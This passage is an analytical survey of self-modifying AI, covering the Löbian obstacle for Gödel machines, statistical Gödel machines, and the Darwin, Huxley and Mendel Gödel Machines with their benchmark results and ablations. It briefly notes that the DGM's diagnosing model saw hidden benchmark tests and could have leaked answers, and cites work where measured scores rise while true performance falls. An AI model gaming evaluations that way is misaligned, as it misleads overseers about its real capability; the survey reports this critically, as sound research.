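*T* can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. This follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves this implication, □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that *T* doesn't prove φ. It thereby proves its own consistency, since "not φ" contradicts *T* only if *T* proves φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so *T* proves φ.

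Let φ be "this action is at least as good as the default". To approve the successor by the easy argument, the machine must prove □φ → φ in *T* for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every possible action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the default. A sound system can't prove that, so it can't prove □φ → φ for every action either. The machine could instead check each of the successor's actions itself, but it would have to predict them all, and much of a successor's value lies in finding things that the original machine couldn't.

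Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this problem the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply the obstacle to Gödel machines, which must prove that switching to a successor is strictly better than carrying on. They find a difficulty in assessing each option. The machine can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is consistent, so it can't establish how well switching would turn out. Nor can it prove that its own system is consistent. If that system is inconsistent, a machine that carries on might "prove" that any action is good and happen to pick the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is strictly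 better.

Adding the missing trust as an axiom would make *T* inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button at some point. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way its goal will be met, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never presses the button. Without the extra axiom, the agent can't complete this argument and presses the button immediately. A solution to the Löbian obstacle also has to avoid this "procrastination paradox".

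Schmidhuber wrote before these objections were raised, but he considered what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive. His answer is that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful for all the later ones it leads to. Because of the Löbian obstacle, such proofs may be rare. The obstacle doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which assumes consistency, but the theorem may apply to few rewrites. The lever example probably still works, because no later discovery could beat pressing the lever, so the machine doesn't have to rely on any future proofs.

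Logicians have found partial solutions. One is a series of systems in which *T*₁ can trust *T*₀, *T*₂ can trust *T*₁, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, but after seven rewrites it has no weaker system left. Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, but only for certain statements, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", which a computer could check for any given *t*. Fallenstein and Soares use the sequence to let their own model agent rewrite itself indefinitely, but they had difficulty adapting their methods to Gödel machines.

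Another approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but one early probabilistic system still suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole plan at once and the world responds only to what it does, not to how its code works. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust any later reasoning. For agents that make one choice at a time, their first result needs the extra assumption that the agent's choices don't work against each other, which they call "bold and unjustifiable".

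### Implementations and weaker guarantees

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing the Gödel machine in 2011 and 2012. They built a virtual machine that could run a Gödel machine written in self-referential code, and used the experience to refine the design. This work mainly addressed how a running program can inspect and change itself, which is a separate problem from finding proofs that a rewrite is useful.

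*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates a small system that changes itself only when it has a proof. The system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can modify the rules of the one below. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a change, but must also supply a proof that it extends the old rules without altering what they already did. The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For example, the system accepted a rule that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

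Amin's system doesn't need axioms about the outside world because the proof shows only that a change preserves existing behaviour, not that it is useful. The conditions for accepting a change can also change if the level above approves, but the core of the Lean checker stays fixed.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The user sets the largest acceptable risk, for example 5%, that the machine will ever adopt a change that isn't an improvement, and each test gets a share of this risk. In one version, the probability that test number *k* wrongly accepts a change is at most 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Each test uses fresh data, which avoids the selection by luck that Gideoni and colleagues found.

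In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a method for calculating areas under curves, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When the program used a quick comparison on eight examples to decide whether to adopt each change, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. No run did so with the statistical Gödel machine. The final success rate was 77.7%, up from 75.8% with the quick comparison, but the method needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change and no limit on the overall error rate did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons.

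The shrinking shares also make small improvements harder to adopt. In a simulated example, the chance of recognizing one small improvement is 29% at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% at the lower rate allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the machine will make only a finite number of changes, however long it runs.

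They also tried the method on an image classifier. Further training at a lower learning rate raised its accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the system adopted the new version. The next candidate gained 0.4 percentage points on the data used to select it but nothing on 25,000 fresh samples, so the system kept the old one. This single run had only two decisions, too few to show how the method performs over a long series of changes.

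A statistical Gödel machine can't modify its evaluator, its test data or its record of the risk it has used up, whereas Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite its own proof searcher. Keeping the evaluator fixed avoids much of the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to approve a new one, but it also rules out the most ambitious kind of self-improvement. The guarantee covers only the score that the user chose. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which a score based on limited testing rises with every update while the true score falls.

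*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines the related risk that a self-modifying learner may stop performing well on new examples. The usual reasoning about held-out tests assumes that researchers fixed the set of possible models in advance, and self-modification can break this assumption.

### Which obstacles AI-written proofs ease

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, which mainly makes proofs easier to find. A language model can try a proof that is likely to work instead of trying every technique in order of length. Its mistakes do no harm because the checker rejects invalid proofs. This helps most with code that has an exact specification. For example, an AI prover could do much of the checking that human experts did on AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for running models.

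Better theorem provers don't supply true axioms about the world. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether the axioms accurately describe an agent's future users. A language model can suggest axioms, but someone still has to compare them with observations.

They also do not remove the last two obstacles, which limit what a formal system can prove, however capable the prover. Löb's theorem applies to an AI that proves theorems as much as to a simple search program. But AI may help find better partial solutions, since finding them is itself a mathematical problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a kind of introspective self-improvement program for language models is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee. If so, the same obstacles apply to it.

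AI provers could therefore make it practical to require proof for some self-changes, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster version. They can't do this for a new tool or prompt, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that it will help.

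## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own code and then tests whether the edit helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that 80 rounds of self-modification raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the project's code pass tests that it can't see.

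The team works at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. It includes Jeff Clune, who described MAP-Elites with Mouret, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead developer. They released the paper in May 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### One round of self-modification

The archive starts with a single agent, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites files, but only whole files. Each round then has five steps:

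1. The parent-selection rule picks an agent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the project to change.
4. The system tests the resulting child on the benchmark.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

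In step 2, o1 also receives the agent's failed solution and the benchmark's hidden tests. Its instructions are to propose a general improvement that would help on any project, written like a feature request for a software engineer. With access to the hidden tests, o1 could pass on the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Because o1 bases each proposal on a failure, the edits are far from blind in Simonton's sense. The foresight is still limited, since only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could edit code afterwards.

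The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Each SWE-bench child first gets ten tasks, and if it shows it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so 41 such tests would account for roughly $14,000 of the run's $22,000 total.

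A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the DGM makes each rewrite first and then uses its score to decide how often to build on it. A benchmark score can't show what a rewrite might lead to later, which the Gödel machine's target theorem takes into account. The archive partly makes up for this because a child that scores badly can stay in it and still have successful descendants.

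The agent can rewrite only its scaffold. The researchers kept these parts fixed:

- the weights of the language models
- the diagnosis by o1
- the parent-selection rule
- the rule for admitting agents to the archive
- the benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues kept the search loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine* fixed because evolving it along with the agent could take exponentially more computation. The public code so keeps the loop and the editable agent in separate files. Hyperagents, a later system, makes the improvement procedure editable.

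### How it chooses a parent

The DGM's parent-selection rule is the one that ShinkaEvolve later adapted. Each agent's weight *w* depends on its score *a*, the share of tasks it solved, and on *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code:

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor has a fixed midpoint, so it equals 0.5 whenever an agent solves half its tasks, however well the other agents do. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. An agent with a perfect score is no longer eligible.

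Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 41% |
| Y | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 49% |
| Z | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 10% |

Y is more likely than X to be the next parent, although it solves far fewer tasks. Once Y has one working child, its weight halves to 0.060 and X becomes the more likely choice again. A child that can't edit code doesn't count, so it leaves Y's weight unchanged. The rule can therefore keep selecting an agent whose edits keep failing.

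Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures only how rarely the search has built on an agent. It doesn't depend on how different the agent's code or behaviour is, so two nearly identical agents without children both get the full bonus.

Below a score of 50%, the first factor roughly doubles with every ten points. Selection therefore favours high scorers quite strongly, but every agent has some chance of being chosen.

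### What 80 rounds produced

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and its best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks. OpenHands, a human-designed scaffold, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same version of Claude. The DGM had caught up with good human engineering from a much weaker start, but hadn't surpassed it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages that mostly involve writing a single file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the edits, but o3-mini solved the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 exercises and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, well above the score of Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for a year.

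The winning SWE-bench agent's lineage contains six edits:

1. If a solution is empty or changes only test files, the agent rejects it and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The viewing tool can show selected lines of a file.
3. The editing tool replaces a given piece of text and leaves the rest of the file alone.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older part.
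5. The agent writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model pick the best.
6. Later attempts can draw on the earlier solutions and their test results.

The third edit was the most productive, and many later agents descend from agent 24, which made it. With the original tool, an agent correcting one line in a 1,000-line file had to rewrite the whole file and could damage any line. With the new tool, it supplies the old text and its replacement. The edit fails if the old text is missing or occurs more than once, so the agent can't change the wrong place by accident.

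Agent 6 had tried to solve the same problem differently. It kept the old command and added options for editing by line number or by matching text, but the text-matching option changed every match in the file. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that implementation details matter. They probably do, but agent 24 had already inherited the ability to view selected lines, which agent 6 lacked, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the editing tools alone.

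In the winning lineage, a child scored lower than its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. Sakana AI's announcement of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says that such weaker ancestors were "instrumental" in later breakthroughs. These two agents may have been worse than their parents but useful for later progress, or they may have been equally good and scored lower by chance, which alone can give a score on 60 tasks a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points. A hill climber would have discarded them in either case, so an archive also protects agents that the evaluator has underrated.

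Three of the six edits (the first, fifth and sixth) concern repeated attempts at a task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the initial one, although cost and score don't always rise together. They didn't test the initial agent with three attempts per task and a simple rule for picking one, so some of the 30-point gain could come from the extra computing rather than from better code-writing.

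### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The paper presents the last row as the DGM without open-ended exploration. This version has no archive, but it also doesn't select by score. Each new agent that works replaces the previous one, even if it is much worse, so one bad edit holds back all later agents. Its failure shows that a search needs some way to avoid building on bad edits, but hill climbing also provides one without an archive.

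The version that always edits the top scorer is the fairer comparison. The full DGM beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, which is some of the more direct evidence that branching from weaker agents helps. On Polyglot, though, the difference was only four exercises (19 solved instead of 15).

The evidence would be stronger with more runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 38.0% wasn't a lucky result. They don't report repeat runs for the reduced versions or for SWE-bench, where a single run was very expensive. Two searches with the same settings can find useful tools at different times, so one run of each version isn't enough to separate this luck from the effect of the archive.

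A SWE-bench run without the archive, or with the initial agent making every edit, also cost less than half as much as the full DGM, at about $10,000. These runs were cheaper partly because only 32.5% of their children could still edit code, and the rest didn't need the longer tests. Still, someone with $22,000 could have run either version twice and kept the better result.

Picking the winner by a noisy score also inflated the results, as it did for the scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested. On Polyglot, the initial agent scored almost the same on the small sample and the full benchmark (14.0% and 14.2%), but the best evolved agent scored 38.0% on the sample and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the measured gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. All the Polyglot figures in the table come from the small sample, so the gaps between versions might also be smaller on the full benchmark.

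### A greedy search with a similar score

A month before the DGM, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, described SICA, a system that also edits its own code but always branches from its best agent so far. SICA stores every earlier agent with its results, and the agent making the next edit can read them for ideas.

SICA's score rewards speed and low cost as well as correct answers. Solving a problem is worth 0.5. The agent can earn up to 0.25 more for spending less than $10 and up to 0.25 for taking less than 300 seconds. It loses half its total if it runs out of time. An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85. If it fails in the same time at the same cost, it still gets 0.35.

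In a run of 15 edits that cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The score reached 38% after four edits, fell to 27% by the eighth and jumped to 47% at the ninth, when the agent built a tool for finding where a piece of code defines a name. It fell back to 27% at the thirteenth edit and peaked at the fourteenth.

SICA thus matched the DGM's score for about a third of the money and without branching from weaker agents, which makes the archive look less necessary than the DGM's ablations suggest. But the two results aren't directly comparable. SICA started with a more elaborate scaffold, including a second model that monitors for stuck agents, and its test set was a quarter the size of the DGM's. Its five-minute time limit also lowered its initial score, and Robeyns and colleagues say much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing.

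Robeyns and colleagues also describe a weakness that an archive should help with. The first ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor start, such as a fixation on storing recently opened files, led to a series of similar ideas. This happened even though SICA's agents could read about all the earlier attempts, including the failures. Ellenberg and colleagues suspected something similar in FunSearch. Branching from a different lineage might work better than reading about it, but Robeyns and colleagues didn't test that.

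SICA gained little on tests of mathematics and science. One of its components, o3-mini, averages 83% on the two tests by itself (87% and 79%), while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps added to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well. A scaffold can help most where the model needs tools, as in a large software project.

### Do the improvements carry over?

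Sakana AI calls the DGM's improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable". To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the best agent from each run a different language model.

| Benchmark | Model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
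| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The evolved scaffold clearly helped other models on SWE-bench. The 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger than the gain in the original run. The poor initial scaffold may be part of the reason, since the newer model did no better with it than the older one had. Tools for viewing and editing parts of a file are useful to almost any model that works on large projects.

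The gain almost disappeared on Polyglot, where the evolved agent solved only about three more of the 225 exercises than the initial one with either version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues say that these results "suggest that the DGM yields improvements that generalize" across models, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the initial agent brought its score to 32.0%, more than the 30.7% that the agent reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of evolution.

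The team also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points more than the initial agent. Tools that help with large projects seem to transfer to small exercises much better than the reverse.

In a third test, a DGM that had practised only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had practised in all the languages. This is good evidence that the improvements didn't depend on Python. The exercises were still of the same kind, so this is a weaker test of generality than a change of benchmark.

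### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that programs better should also be better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a programming task. The DGM's claim to recursive self-improvement depends on this assumption. If it is wrong, the DGM is an ordinary search that stores agents instead of algorithms for sorting or rules for packing.

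The best evidence for the assumption comes from a version that keeps the archive and the parent-selection rule but has the initial agent make every edit. It scored 11 points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of the children that the initial agent produced. If these edits were independent trials, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Edits in the same lineage aren't independent, though, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

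The Polyglot results are harder to reconcile with the assumption. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and o3-mini attempted the benchmark exercises. Self-modification should therefore depend on how well the evolved scaffold works with Claude, and the scaffold raised Claude's Polyglot score by only 1.3 points. Yet letting evolved agents make the edits seemed to add ten points to the final result. Perhaps the new editing tools help with changes to an agent's code, which is a larger project than a Polyglot exercise. Or the ten points may be mostly luck, since they amount to five exercises in one comparison.

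The improved agents also do only part of the self-improvement. The model o1, which stays the same throughout the run, analyzes the failures and proposes changes. An agent that gets better at coding may implement these proposals more reliably, but it doesn't get better at coming up with them. Zhang and colleagues say that the agent could in principle diagnose its own failures, and that they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

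*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes one of the DGM's successors, warns that a model that is stronger at coding but weaker at general reasoning may produce weaker self-improvement. A benchmark task comes with a description of what to fix, but choosing a useful change to an agent requires judgement about why the agent fails. A coding score doesn't directly measure that judgement.

A more direct test would give the initial agent and an evolved agent the same parents and the same proposals, then compare their children over many trials. The existing ablation comes close, but its archive diverges from the full DGM's after the first few rounds, so the two versions soon edit different agents. Without such a test, Sakana AI goes too far in saying that higher coding scores mean the DGM "has also gotten better at improving itself". The claim may well be true of the SWE-bench run, where the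 evidence is reasonably good.

Even then, one agent's improvement at editing doesn't show that progress will speed up, because the useful changes that remain may become harder to find.

### The scores and newer models

The DGM's scores are no longer competitive. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces the rapid rise in SWE-bench results. GPT-4 with a simple search for relevant code solved about 1.7% of tasks, and SWE-agent, a scaffold that helped the model work with files more effectively, raised this to about 12.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset that the DGM also used, the best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

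Newer models can exceed the DGM's Polyglot score without any evolution. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) started from a scaffold that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. It solved 57.4% of 145 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.0% with the older GPT-4o. The retry makes a direct comparison with the DGM's initial agent unfair, but the 35-point gap between the two models is twice the gain from the DGM's Polyglot run.

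In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues reran the DGM with a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They evolved it on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks. Its score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, averaged over three runs. Each run took about 43 hours and cost about $45, compared with two weeks and $22,000 for the original.

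The improvements didn't carry over this time. On samples of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the evolved agents scored 63.3% and 62.7%, slightly below the initial agent's 64.0% on each. A single run with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, gained 17 points on the practice tasks, six on Verified and nothing on Polyglot. The 86.7% comes from the same tasks that guided the search, so some of the gain is probably adaptation to those tasks. The original DGM had more room to improve in general ways because its scaffold and model were both much weaker at the start.

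Ren and colleagues were testing their own method, ELITE, which doesn't measure its agents' performance while they evolve. In each round, the agent makes seven separate changes to copies of itself, reads the resulting code, and combines the changes that seem to fit together. The system accepts the new version if checks show that it runs and can use its tools. ELITE keeps no archive of agents to branch from. It reached 85.6% on the practice benchmark, 73.3% on Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot, for about $8 a run.

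A simpler variant of ELITE makes one change at a time, which makes it similar to the version of the DGM that always edits the latest working agent. That DGM version gained only three points on SWE-bench in 2025. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ELITE variant rose from 60.0% to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro without any benchmark scores to guide it. However, Ren and colleagues ran it only once, and it gained nothing on the other two benchmarks.

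One reason is that the starting agent was easy to improve. In the first successful round of one ELITE run, six of the seven changes raised its score to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh broke it almost completely. When nearly any sensible edit works, a search has little need for stepping stones. As models get better at editing code, experiments that start from a weak scaffold will therefore be less useful for testing whether an archive helps.

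Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE on a more established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. After six accepted changes, its score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, from 70.0% to 78.0% on the Verified sample and from 72.0% to 78.0% on the Polyglot sample. So changes to a scaffold can still help a strong current model, but these added much less than the 30 points the DGM gained from its weak start.

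## The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines, which change how lineages are chosen and used

The Darwin Gödel Machine's parent-selection rule favours agents that solve more tasks, on the assumption that they will have better descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) favours agents whose descendants have done well, even if the agents' own scores are modest. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's way of choosing agents but usually bases each edit on a comparison of two attempts instead of on a single failure.

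A team including Jürgen Schmidhuber at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia released the HGM paper in October 2025.

### Does a high score predict good descendants?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, ran HGM, the DGM and SICA, then compared, for each agent in the finished family trees, the score used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. The DGM and SICA choose parents by the agent's own score, while HGM uses a pooled score for the agent and all its descendants. For this test, they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled score, so that it didn't include the result it was being used to predict.

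The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the weighted figures, predictions based on more tests count more.

| System | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot | Polyglot, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HGM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform. Wang and colleagues call this the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch", where metaproductivity is an agent's capacity to lead to better agents in later generations. The pooled score is a better predictor, though only slightly better on SWE-bench without the weighting.

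Part of the mismatch may be noise. A score from a few dozen tasks is imprecise, which lowers the correlation even if an agent's true ability predicts its descendants' ability perfectly. Pooling results from a whole family gives a more precise estimate, an advantage Wang and colleagues also mention.

Rong He's study of the DGM's public logs, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), makes this explanation more plausible. It simulated the SWE-bench run with edits that had no effect on average, whichever agent was the parent. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the real run's 50%. No simulated agent was inherently better than another at producing good descendants, so the DGM's results don't show that real agents differ in this ability.

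In other searches too, the highest-scoring parent doesn't always lead to the best descendant. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for algorithms that train language models. One round kept three parents, which scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The best later descendant scored 52.5 and came from the lowest-scoring parent, while the top scorer's branch never got past 48.4. Over 21 such rounds, the top scorer led to the best descendant in ten, and chance would produce seven.

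*Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied the same editing procedure to four groups of four parents. The top scorer's children did not improve the most in any group. But this would happen about a third of the time even if scores were unrelated to improvement, and a high scorer has less room to improve.

### Clade-level metaproductivity

A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues borrow the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and define the clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* as:

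CMP(*T*, *a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)], where *a*′ ranges over the clade of *a* in *T*_B

*T* is the current archive, *T*_B is the archive when the budget runs out, and *U*(*a*′) is the share of tasks that agent *a*′ can solve. E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in *a*'s branch when the search ends. This form of the definition assumes that the system can then identify the best agent.

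Nobody can calculate CMP during the search, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. HGM estimates it from the tests that *a* and its existing descendants have taken:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed / (tests passed + tests failed)

In this invented family tree, agent P has the highest score but weak children, while Q is middling and has strong children.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Own score | Estimated CMP |
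| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the start) | none | 8 of 20 | 40% | 76/160 = 47.5% |
| P | A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 26/60 = 43.3% |
| P1 | P | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% |
| P2 | P | 6 of 20 | 30% | 30% |
| Q | A | 9 of 20 | 45% | 42/80 = 52.5% |
| Q1 | Q | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% |
| Q2 | Q | 22 of 40 | 55% | 55% |

SICA would edit P because it has the highest score. HGM ranks Q above P because Q's family has passed a larger share of its tests, and it ranks Q1 and Q2 higher still. The DGM's rule would also favour Q1 and Q2, since neither has children yet, but it would rank P above Q.

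### Testing an old agent or creating a new one

HGM picks agents by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain values. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates, then picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. The distribution is Beta(1 + passed, 1 + failed), which is wide after a few tests and narrow after many, so a little-tested agent still has some chance of being picked.

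Between P and Q alone, Q would win about 86% of the draws, compared with about 17% if the system used only their own scores. HGM also explores less as the budget runs out, because it multiplies both numbers in the distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With half the budget left, Q would win about 93% of the draws.

The DGM tests every child as soon as it exists, and keeps going to the end of the current stage even if the child fails nine tasks in a row. HGM gives out tests one task at a time and decides before each step whether to test an existing agent or create a new one. It creates one if

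*N*^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the archive,

where *N* is the number of tests so far. After 100 tests the left side is 15.8, so HGM adds agents until it has 16. After 800 tests it has about 56 agents, with an average of 14 tests each. The same 800 tests would let the DGM try only 13 agents on all 60 tasks of its first two stages. When HGM decides to test, it uses Thompson sampling again, but this time with each agent's own results, so promising agents get more tests.

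At the end of a run, HGM picks the winner by a cautious estimate that penalizes agents that have taken few tests. In one run in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, which uses the same rule, the winner had passed 91% of its 35 tests and was chosen over an agent that had passed all four of its tests.

When agents are tested on different tasks, one can score well just because it happened to get easy tasks, as Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) point out in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*. Wang and colleagues noticed that when many tests run at once, easy tasks finish sooner, so an agent's early results look too good. They say this bias nearly disappears after 50 tests, but the average agent gets far fewer.

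Fu and colleagues' own system, SIFT, tests every agent on the same tasks and has a language model compare the agents' code to judge which is more promising. In one search on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent with the highest search score solved 28.1% of the full benchmark, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the language model ranked first solved 36.7%, although its search score was slightly lower than the top scorer's.

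### How close is HGM to a Gödel machine?

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could do everything a Gödel machine would do, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it.
- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
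- The budget is finite and known.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.
- Finding proofs uses none of it.

In this simplified setting, the machine has a current agent and a newly created child. It keeps one of them, creates the next child from it, and repeats this until the budget runs out. It can never return to a discarded branch, so the final agent must come from the branch it kept. The expected result of keeping an agent is therefore its CMP. A machine with access to both CMP values would keep the agent with the higher one, which a Gödel machine's proofs would also support.

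The assumptions remove much of what makes a real Gödel machine impractical. For example, Schmidhuber's optimality theorem accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, while the new theorem treats proofs as taking no time. The new theorem shows that perfect forecasts are enough to make the best choices, but it doesn't bound how much worse the choices become when the forecasts are wrong.

HGM's forecasts can be wrong partly because CMP is the expected maximum of future scores, but the estimate is an average of past results. Suppose one clade has an agent that solves 90% of tasks and another that solves 10%, while a second clade has two agents that each solve 50%. With equal numbers of tests per agent, both estimates are about 50%, although the first clade has a much better agent. Giving more tests to strong agents brings the estimate closer to the best agent's score. If the 90% agent takes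 30 tests and the 10% agent takes ten, the first clade's estimate rises to 28/40 = 70%.

When an agent has no descendants, HGM's estimate depends only on the agent's own score, the weak predictor that HGM was meant to replace. The estimate also ignores how much of the budget is left, even though a slowly improving lineage is worth more with 50 edits left than with two.

### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

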